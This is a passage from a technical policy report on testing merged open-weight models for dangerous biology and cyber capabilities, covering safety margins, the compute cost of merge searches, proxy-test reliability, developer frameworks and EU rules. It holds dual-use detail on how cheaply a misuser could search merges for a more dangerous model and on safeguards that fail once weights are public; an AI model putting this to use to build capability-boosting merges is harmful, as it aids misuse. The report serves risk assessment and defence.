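where the margin m covers the most by which a merge might beat training, plus measurement error. The harmless tests just described would help to set it. For each of n skills, the developer would record how far the best merge beat the best trained model, and use the largest of these differences as the first part of m. If the dangerous skill behaves like the harmless ones, the chance that its difference is larger still is 1/(n + 1). Nineteen skills would bring this down to 5%.

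The Japanese mathematics experiment gives one such difference, which is 8.8 points, or 12.0 counting the best layer stack. With only one skill measured, the chance that the next skill's difference is larger is one half.

Measurement error can take up much of the margin. Wallace and colleagues used 52 questions from TroubleshootingBench, and the indicative threshold was 36.4%. A model whose true accuracy was exactly at the threshold would have a standard error of

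√(0.364 × 0.636/52) = 6.7 percentage points

and would score below about 25% one time in twenty. Allowing 11 points for this error and 8.8 for merging, the trained model would have to score below about 17%. A longer test would reduce the first allowance but not the second.

A margin works best when a model is far from dangerous in every skill that the harm requires. The gpt-oss model was not in that position in biology. METR reports that o3 had exceeded the expert level on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting. The trained gpt-oss was not far behind o3, so a merge that improved mainly at troubleshooting might have changed the result. A merge search would have been worth running even after the malicious fine-tuning.

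The distance was greater in cybersecurity, because no model completed any of the simulated attacks unaided. But a score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from succeeding. To calculate a margin, the developer would need easier tasks or partial credit, so that a model could score above zero before it became dangerous.

Outsiders can't calculate how much room the gpt-oss results left for merging because they don't know the threshold for the High level. When METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for that level, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

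## How much compute a merge search would need

A developer deciding whether to add a merge search to its worst-case fine-tuning test needs to know what the search would cost. A simple formula gives the total:

cost = N × (t_merge + t_test) + K × t_full

N is the number of merges the search builds, t_merge is the time to build one, and t_test is the time to score it on the proxy test. K is the number of finalists, and t_full is the time to run the full dangerous-capability evaluation on one finalist. The times are usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

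### Building and testing a merge

Testing a merge takes longer than building it unless the test is very short. Crisostomi timed both steps for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia 4090, a gaming graphics card. Building a merge took 160 seconds, and testing it on ten questions took 45. In longer trials on the same card, building and testing together took about 3.5 minutes with 20 questions, 7 minutes with 100 and 90 minutes with 1,000. Building therefore takes roughly three quarters of the total time with 20 questions but only 3% with 1,000. If the test is an agent task that runs for hours, building adds very little to the total.

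Some merges also take longer to test than others. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AP-BMM*, merged a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly. Models write one token at a time, so the merges that reasoned more took much longer to test. Suppose eight processors test one merge each, and none can start another until all eight have finished. If seven finish in 5 minutes and the last takes 20, about two thirds of their combined time is idle. *AP-BMM* avoids this by giving each processor a new merge as soon as it is free. A tester could also save time by cutting off long answers, but that would lower the scores of the merges that reason most, which may be the most capable ones.

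### Published running times

Two research groups have designed searches to use less compute. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) makes a search like Akiba and colleagues' feasible on a single gaming graphics card. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) chooses a merge of eight parents after testing only 36 models. The table lists their running times alongside others.

| Search | Models tested | Processor | Time |
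|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues' search, as estimated by Akizuki and colleagues | 1,000 | A100 | 83 hours |
| The same search, as estimated by Mencattini and colleagues | 1,000 | 4090 | 62 days |
| MERGE³ with 100 questions | 175 | 4090 | 21 hours |
| MERGE³ with 20 questions | 175 | 4090 | 10 hours |
| SLIM, 9-billion-parameter model | 36 | H100 | 5.2 hours |
| SLIM, 8-billion-parameter model | 36 | H100 | 3.9 hours |
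| Darwin-27B-Opus | Not stated | H100 | About 5 hours |

The first two rows describe nearly the same work, but the estimates differ by a factor of 18. Akizuki and colleagues needed about five minutes for each merge. The A100 is a faster processor, but software probably explains much of the difference, since the slower setup processed only eight questions at a time. A tester estimating how large a search a misuser could afford should assume the efficient setup.

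The five-hour time for Darwin-27B-Opus is hard to reconcile with the procedure that Kim and colleagues describe. They state 30 evaluation runs per candidate, or 5,940 answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. If each answer is 5,000 tokens long, each candidate needs about 30 million tokens. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, or 54 billion for this model, and an H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In five hours it could write at most 333 million tokens, enough for 11 candidates, and real speeds are well below this limit. With a population of 50 and at least five generations, the second phase could have included 250 candidates.

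Five hours is plausible only if very few merge recipes reached the second phase, or if the tests during the search were much shorter than the final one. Kim and colleagues say that only a small set did. They also report 134 minutes for a 31-billion-parameter model, less than half the time they report for the 27-billion-parameter one, although they describe running time as roughly proportional to size. Five hours is therefore not a safe estimate of how long a thorough search of such a model would take.

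### Asking fewer questions

MERGE³ shortens the test with item response theory, a method that examiners use for tests such as the SAT. It gives the probability that model m answers question i correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i·γ_m + β_i))

Here γ_m is a list of the model's abilities, 15 numbers in this case. The list α_i describes how much the question draws on each ability, and β_i is its difficulty. The method has five steps:

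1. Estimate α and β for every question from the answers that many other models gave on a public leaderboard.
2. Give each parent the full test and estimate its abilities from its answers.
3. Give each merge a small random sample of the questions, such as 20.
4. Assume that the merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, γ = w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂, and find the weights that best fit its answers.
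5. Predict its answers to the remaining questions, and combine these predictions with the real answers to estimate its score on the full test.

The assumption in step 4 makes such a short test usable, because twenty answers are too few to estimate 15 abilities but may be enough to estimate two weights.

The method can detect a merge that combines its parents' skills. Suppose there are only two abilities, mathematics and Japanese, and the parents have abilities (2, 0) and (0, 2). Suppose also that a question needs both abilities, with α = (1, 1) and β = 3. Each parent has a 27% chance of answering it correctly. If both weights are 1, the merge has abilities (2, 2) and a 73% chance.

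But if both parents score zero on some third ability, every weighted sum of their scores on it is also zero, so a merge that had gained this ability would appear to lack it. If 3% of the questions need the ability, a random sample of 20 contains none of them 54% of the time. Even when the sample includes one, the two weights can't represent the gain. The search could then discard an unusually dangerous merge because its estimated score was ordinary. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that abilities may not combine linearly when parents interfere with each other. They defend the assumption of linearity on the grounds that their estimates were more accurate than those of standard methods on six published merges.

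MERGE³ reduced the computation for scoring merges about fiftyfold, from about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to 7.7 × 10¹⁶. Testing 175 merges instead of 1,000 accounts for a factor of almost six, and shorter tests account for the remaining factor of nine. The resulting merges were weaker, scoring 42% when the search used 100 questions and 34% when it used 20. Akiba and colleagues' merge scored 49% in this comparison. The merges did not all have the same parent models, so the shorter search may not explain the whole difference.

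Crisostomi reports an average error of 5.7 points when the method estimates scores on grade-school mathematics. Small errors in the estimates can add up to a larger loss in the search. Let F be a merge's true score and F̂ its estimate, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If r* is the best recipe and r̂ the one with the highest estimate, then

F(r̂) ≥ F̂(r̂) − ε ≥ F̂(r*) − ε ≥ F(r*) − 2ε

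So the search may return a merge up to 2ε worse than the best one available. If ε were 5.7 points, the loss could reach 11.4 points. It could be greater, since 5.7 is an average and some errors are larger.

Step 1 is also a problem for a dangerous-capability test. A private test has no public leaderboard, so the tester would first have to run it on many other models.

A simpler way to ask fewer questions is to test in stages, as Song and Zheng describe in their survey. A tester could give 1,000 merges 50 questions each, the best 200 another 250 each, and the best 40 another 1,000 each. That takes 140,000 answers, compared with a million if every merge answers 1,000 questions. Staged testing would tend to miss a merge that is better only at the hardest tenth of the questions, because the first stage includes only about five of those.

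### Predicting scores from a few merges

The surrogate that Akizuki and colleagues trained for SMM-Bench would rank a random pair of unseen merges correctly about 94% of the time on the search problems and 90% on the test problems. But scoring the 133,404 merges used to build it would take about 11,000 GPU-hours at five minutes each, 133 times as long as a search with 1,000 merges. A surrogate like this is worth building only if many searches will use it, as in their comparison of algorithms. It also uses decision trees, which seldom predict a score much higher than any in their training data, so it could underestimate an exceptional merge.

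Jeong and colleagues use a much cheaper surrogate. They test each parent alone and each pair merged in equal shares, then fit a quadratic curve through the results. With T parents this takes T(T + 1)/2 tests, or 36 for eight parents. If M_k is the score of parent k, M_ij the score of the even merge of parents i and j, and λ_k the share of parent k, the predicted score is

M̂ = Σ λ_k(2λ_k − 1)M_k + Σ 4λ_iλ_j M_ij

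where the second sum covers every pair. Suppose two parents score 40 and 50 and their even merge scores 60. For a merge with a quarter of the first parent and three quarters of the second, the prediction is −5 + 18.75 + 45 = 58.75. The predicted best merge has 58% of the second parent and scores 60.4.

Jeong and colleagues checked the surrogate's predictions on 150 new merges for each of two models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Each merge combined all eight parents and was scored by its average over five fields, including mathematics, programming and safety. The rank correlation between predicted and measured averages was 0.94 for Gemma and 0.96 for Llama, where 1 means a perfect ordering. For Gemma's mathematics scores alone, the correlation was −0.24, so the surrogate tended to rank the better merges lower. A surrogate that predicts the average well could therefore rank merges badly on the one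 dangerous skill a tester is interested in.

The surrogate is also limited to merges whose shares add up to 1. On Llama, an evolutionary search without this limit reached an average of 58.9 after 40 tests, while the merge chosen using the surrogate scored 56.6. The formula includes terms for pairs of parents but has no terms for combinations of three. If a task needs three skills from three different parents, each parent and each pair may fail it, and the surrogate will predict that the merge of all three fails too.

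### Choosing a recipe without a search

*SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a prediction. It measures how similar two models are, for instance in their weights, their internal activity and the probabilities they give to the next word on a small set of sample texts. A small neural network uses these measurements to predict how well the pair would score under each of three merging methods: plain averaging, TIES, and SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line. The user then builds only the merge with the highest predicted score.

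For larger groups, the network also chooses the order in which to merge the models. This saves a lot of testing. Four models can be merged in 24 orders, with a choice of three methods at each of the three steps, which gives 648 possible plans.

The network first has to learn from the results of real merges. Bolton and colleagues trained it on 240 pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, each merged by all three methods, so they had to test 720 merges. None of the methods was best for most pairs. On new pairs, the network's choices closed an average of 65.0% of the gap between a weaker model and the specialist in a field, compared with 41.8% for the best single method. They also used the same network, without retraining, on trios of models with 111 billion parameters. Its merges scored 7.8% below the specialists, while the best single method scored 12.4% below.

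These results help someone who wants a good general model, but they are of little use for finding the most dangerous merge. Every merge gave both models equal weight at each step, so the network can't be used to choose unequal weights. It was also trained on scores in the specialists' own subjects, where merges did worse on average than the specialist. It therefore had little opportunity to learn what distinguishes a merge that surpasses all its parents on a task that combines their skills.

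### A worked budget

Suppose the new model has 7 billion parameters. Building a merge and running the proxy test takes 5 minutes on one processor, and a realistic test of the merge as an agent takes 10 GPU-hours. Fully testing 1,000 merges then takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 GPU-hours. Screening them with the proxy and fully testing the best 20 takes

1,000 × 5/60 + 20 × 10 = 83 + 200 = 283 GPU-hours

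Searching over the choice of parents can take much more compute than this. There are 220 ways to choose three parents from twelve, and searching 1,000 merges for each trio takes 220 × 83.3, or about 18,300 GPU-hours, with the proxy alone. Fully testing the top-scoring merge from each trio adds 2,200 GPU-hours. A surrogate like Jeong and colleagues' covers all twelve parents with 78 tests, which take 6.5 GPU-hours. But it has no terms for trios, so it can't replace the trio searches if the danger comes from three skills combined.

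The cost of running a model grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights it uses for each token. If both tests become ten times as expensive for a model ten times as large, the totals in GPU-hours are:

| Plan | 7 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test of 1,000 merges | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Proxy for 1,000, full test of 20 | 283 | 2,830 | 28,300 |
| Proxy search of all 220 trios | 18,300 | 183,000 | 1.8 million |

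Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, so they cost less to test than models of the same size that use all of them. At $2 an hour, the screened search costs about $570 for the smallest model and $57,000 for the largest. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker for gpt-oss, who has a million dollars for computing, could afford 17 such searches of the largest model.

### When the proxy is poor

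These savings depend on how well the proxy predicts the real test. Suppose both scores follow bell curves across 1,000 merges, with a given correlation between them. The table shows how likely the 20 finalists are to include the merge that scores highest on the real test. It also shows how many finalists the tester needs for a 90% chance of including that merge, and how much compute that takes for the 7-billion-parameter model.

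| Correlation | Chance that the best merge is among 20 finalists | Finalists needed for a 90% chance | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 12 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 61% | 95 | 1,030 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 310 | 3,180 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 600 | 6,080 |

If the proxy's correlation with the full test is 0.5, the tester has to fully test almost a third of the merges, and at 0.3 the proxy saves less than half the compute. A directed search is affected more, because the proxy also determines which merges the search builds. If the proxy measures the wrong skill, the search moves away from the most dangerous merges, and the tester won't find them however many finalists it fully tests. Before relying on a proxy, a tester should run both the proxy and the full test on a few dozen varied merges to estimate the correlation.

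### Searching before a deadline

More processors can't always make a search faster. Random merges can all run at once, but CMA-ES needs the scores from one generation before it can create the next. Even if all the merges in a generation are tested at once, the 111 generations of Akiba and colleagues' search would take at least 9 hours with a 5-minute test and at least 46 days with a 10-hour test. Splitting the test's tasks among processors shortens each generation, but only down to the length of the longest task. Larger generations reduce the number of rounds but require more merges.

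The developer has to cover every field in which the model might be dangerous, while a misuser needs only one success in one field and has no release date to meet. Suppose the developer searches four fields, repeats each search five times to allow for bad luck, and does all of this with and without the new model to measure marginal risk. Those 40 searches would take about 11,300 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and cost $23,000. For the 700-billion-parameter model, they would cost about $2.3 million.

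A large developer has enough compute for this, but human work may be harder to scale. Forty searches with 20 finalists each produce 800 merges to evaluate. If experts spend five hours marking each merge's long answers, they need 4,000 hours. The developer could reduce this by marking only the few best merges in each field by hand, but that again relies on quicker tests to pick them.

A misuser can also make up for having less compute by waiting, because search methods improve and new parent models appear. MERGE³, for example, cut the compute needed for a search fiftyfold, though with some loss of accuracy. A thirteenth parent would add 66 trios to the 220, and searching all 66 with the proxy would take a tester another 5,500 GPU-hours. A misuser may need to search only one of them if the new model's description shows that it has the missing skill.

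## What developers and regulators require today

No developer appears to have published a dangerous-capability test of merges before releasing a model's weights. Few have even published tests of fine-tuned versions. EU rules give developers of the most capable models some reason to test merges, but probably place no duty on most people who make merges.

### What developers report

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten popular open-weight model families released in 2025, one from each of the ten organizations with the most downloads. The table shows how many reported each kind of safeguard.

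| Safeguard | Families reporting it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing tampered versions | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

They also checked six image and video models and found no reports of the last four safeguards for any of them. Developers may have done work they did not report. Thinking Machines Lab has since published its fine-tuning tests of Inkling.

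Developers have no standard test for tampering. Casper and colleagues note that results depend heavily on training settings, and that researchers measure attack size in different units, such as training steps, computation or effort. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that make a model look safe. They list merging among the changes known to weaken a model's safety, but no public test framework covers all of these changes.

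Amazon's first open-weight model shows how a safety policy written for closed models can be inadequate. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on December 1 and told customers they could customize it with their own data. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its licence lets people modify and redistribute it if they follow an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

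In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon commits to "maximal capability evaluations" before it deploys a frontier model, to find the outer bounds of what the model can do. For an open-weight model, those bounds depend on what other people can turn it into. Amazon lists benchmarks, attempts by experts to break the model's safeguards, and studies of how much the model helps people, but doesn't mention merging or the release of weights. Several of its safeguards also assume that Amazon keeps control of the model. Anyone running Ergo on their own computers can switch off its input and output filters, and measures against weight theft are useless once the weights are public.

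Amazon also promises to retest a deployed model before any major update that could make it more capable. This promise covers Amazon's own updates but not merges by others. The company says it will revise the framework at least once a year, so a newer version may have applied to Ergo.

The framework commits Amazon to publishing information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. Amazon did so for Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model that Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) evaluated in the framework's three risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. No comparable report on Ergo seems to have appeared in the first days after its release.

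Meta has made a more explicit commitment about open models. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta says that the framework's standards apply to open releases as well as closed ones. This is useful, but it could still mean testing only the version that Meta publishes. To cover merges, the commitment would have to state which modified versions Meta will build and test.

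A developer can also keep its strongest model closed, so that nobody outside the company can merge that model's weights. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* cites Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that Meta generally keeps its strongest model closed for security and performance reasons.

### What the EU rules imply for merges

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not cover frontier models. A model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk must meet all the requirements, whatever its licence. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. TechCentral.ie reports that the European Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

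Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused and must show compliance another way. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy, based mainly on the code, for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable.

Several of the code's requirements bear on merges, though it does not prescribe a merge search. It requires tests to match the methods of realistic misusers, and gives fine-tuning as an example. Anyone with a laptop can merge open-weight models, so a developer who tests neither merges nor fine-tuned versions would struggle to meet this standard. A developer who tests only fine-tuned versions would need evidence that no merge would be more capable.

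Signatories must also leave a safety margin for abilities that their tests failed to reveal and for improvements after the assessment. For merges, the margin would have to cover the chance that the search missed the best recipe, as well as parent models that other people publish later. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so each developer has to justify its own.

The code also requires a new assessment when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. A published merge that scored above the developer's threshold would surely count. A strong new parent model might count too, because it could make such a merge possible. Signatories generally have to update the safety reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

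### When a merger becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, people who modify a model normally take on legal duties of their own when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. If they can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new duties cover only the modification.

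Merge searches appear to fall far below these limits. OpenAI used about 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, and a third of that is 700,000. The screened search budgeted earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model takes 2,830 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of that third. The search for the Japanese mathematics merge used about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/8,000 of a third of 10²³.

This comparison is an inference from the published limits, not a ruling by the Commission. It counts all the computation used to score merges as training, but regulators might not count that computation at all. They might also count the training of the other parent models, which would change little if the parents were lightly fine-tuned versions of one base model. But if someone stacked layers from two separately trained models of similar size, the second model's training alone could exceed a third of the first's.

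If regulators don't count the computation used to train the parent models, a limit based on computation is a poor guide to the danger of a merge, because a modification that takes almost no computation can still add an important skill.

### Who should test a merge

The original developer is the strongest candidate for responsibility because only it can still decide to keep the weights private. It usually also has more computing power, private test questions and access to experts than anyone who later modifies the model. The main objection is that it can't test parent models that don't exist yet. It also pays for tests that competitors may skip. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models.

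Releasing a model in stages could reduce the problem of unknown parents. Casper and colleagues describe services that let customers fine-tune a model before its weights are public, while the developer monitors their use. The developer could then choose its stand-ins for future parents based on the specialties customers train for. People with unusual or secret data might avoid these services, so the stand-ins could still miss some of the most important specialist models.

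The person who makes a merge knows the exact recipe and can test the finished model. It is reasonable to require this testing of a company such as VIDRAFT, which can run large searches and publishes the results. But giving dangerous-capability tests to thousands of hobbyists would also give people who would misuse them a better objective for their own searches. Someone who wants a dangerous merge would not report it anyway.

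Anyone who publishes a strong new specialist model is in much the same position as the original developer. A biology company that retrains an open model on private data knows what its version can do and can still withhold it. The other models it could be merged with are already public, so the company can search merges of the actual models instead of relying on stand-ins. A duty to test based on how much a version improves on a relevant skill, rather than on how much computation its training used, would apply to this company and spare most hobbyists. But someone would have to measure the improvement before knowing whether the duty applies.

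Hosting sites such as Hugging Face receive new models from many publishers and can remove them. Suppose a site receives 1,000 models a day, each with 7 billion parameters. At the 5 minutes per model assumed earlier, running a quick proxy test on all of them would take 83 GPU-hours a day, or about $170 at $2 an hour. A realistic agent test at 10 GPU-hours per model would cost $20,000 a day. Merging each new model with ten strong siblings and running the quick test on every merge would take 833 GPU-hours a day, not counting any search for the best merge weights.

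Hosting sites would also have to identify which models are related. Casper and colleagues say that mapping a whole platform with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and that these methods don't yet handle merges with several parents. Merging can also erase watermarks, the hidden signals that developers use to identify a model's output. Even a perfect system would miss merges that people keep on their own computers. A site can do the most good by spotting strong new parent models and restricting access to them before they spread.

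Companies that run models for customers could also act as a checkpoint by refusing to run merges that no one has tested. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, proposes legal obligations for these companies. It also proposes that developers test, before an open release, how well a model resists edits that remove its refusals. However, people don't always need a company to run a model for them, even a large one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that its 816-billion-parameter model can run on Apple desktop computers.

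Independent researchers could test merges of public models without waiting for any of these companies. But Casper and colleagues say that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against researchers who test safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

### When to test again

A developer can't repeat a full merge search every time someone uploads a new version, but it can work out in advance how good a new parent would have to be to matter. In the earlier invented example of a task that needs both specialist knowledge and planning, the threshold was a 0.60 chance of success, and the best planner did its part 0.80 of the time. If a merge can at best match the stronger parent at each part, a new specialist must have the knowledge at least

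0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

of the time before a merge of the two could reach the threshold. A specialist at 0.70 would bring the merge to at most 0.56. The one at 0.90 in that example is well above the cut-off and should lead to a new search.

The cut-off falls as other parents improve. If someone publishes a planner with a success rate of 0.90, a specialist needs only 0.67, so the one at 0.70 now meets the cut-off as well. The developer should also set the cut-off somewhat low, because merges sometimes beat both parents at a single skill. Developers and hosting sites can then screen new models with short tests of each skill, and search merges only when the scores reach the cut-off. This method works only if the tester has correctly identified the skills that the harm requires.

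A new base model usually calls for a different kind of retest. On October 15, 2026, Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable US open-weight model. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon reported that Ergo solved 74.2% of tasks on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 56.6% for Meta's model. The two models differ in size, so people can't merge their weights. But a stronger public model raises the baseline for marginal risk, so a comparison made in October may already be out of date for a December release. People can also use the new model's answers to train better specialists from the older one.

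Better search methods matter too. For instance, a method that reliably blended separately trained models would allow merges between models that testers had treated as incompatible. Developers may overlook such gradual improvements, so they also need a fixed schedule. The code's six-month interval could work for the most capable models.

Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to what gpt-oss would add to existing technology, because retesting a model can't undo its release. A later merge search can still warn people who defend against attacks and inform decisions about the next model.
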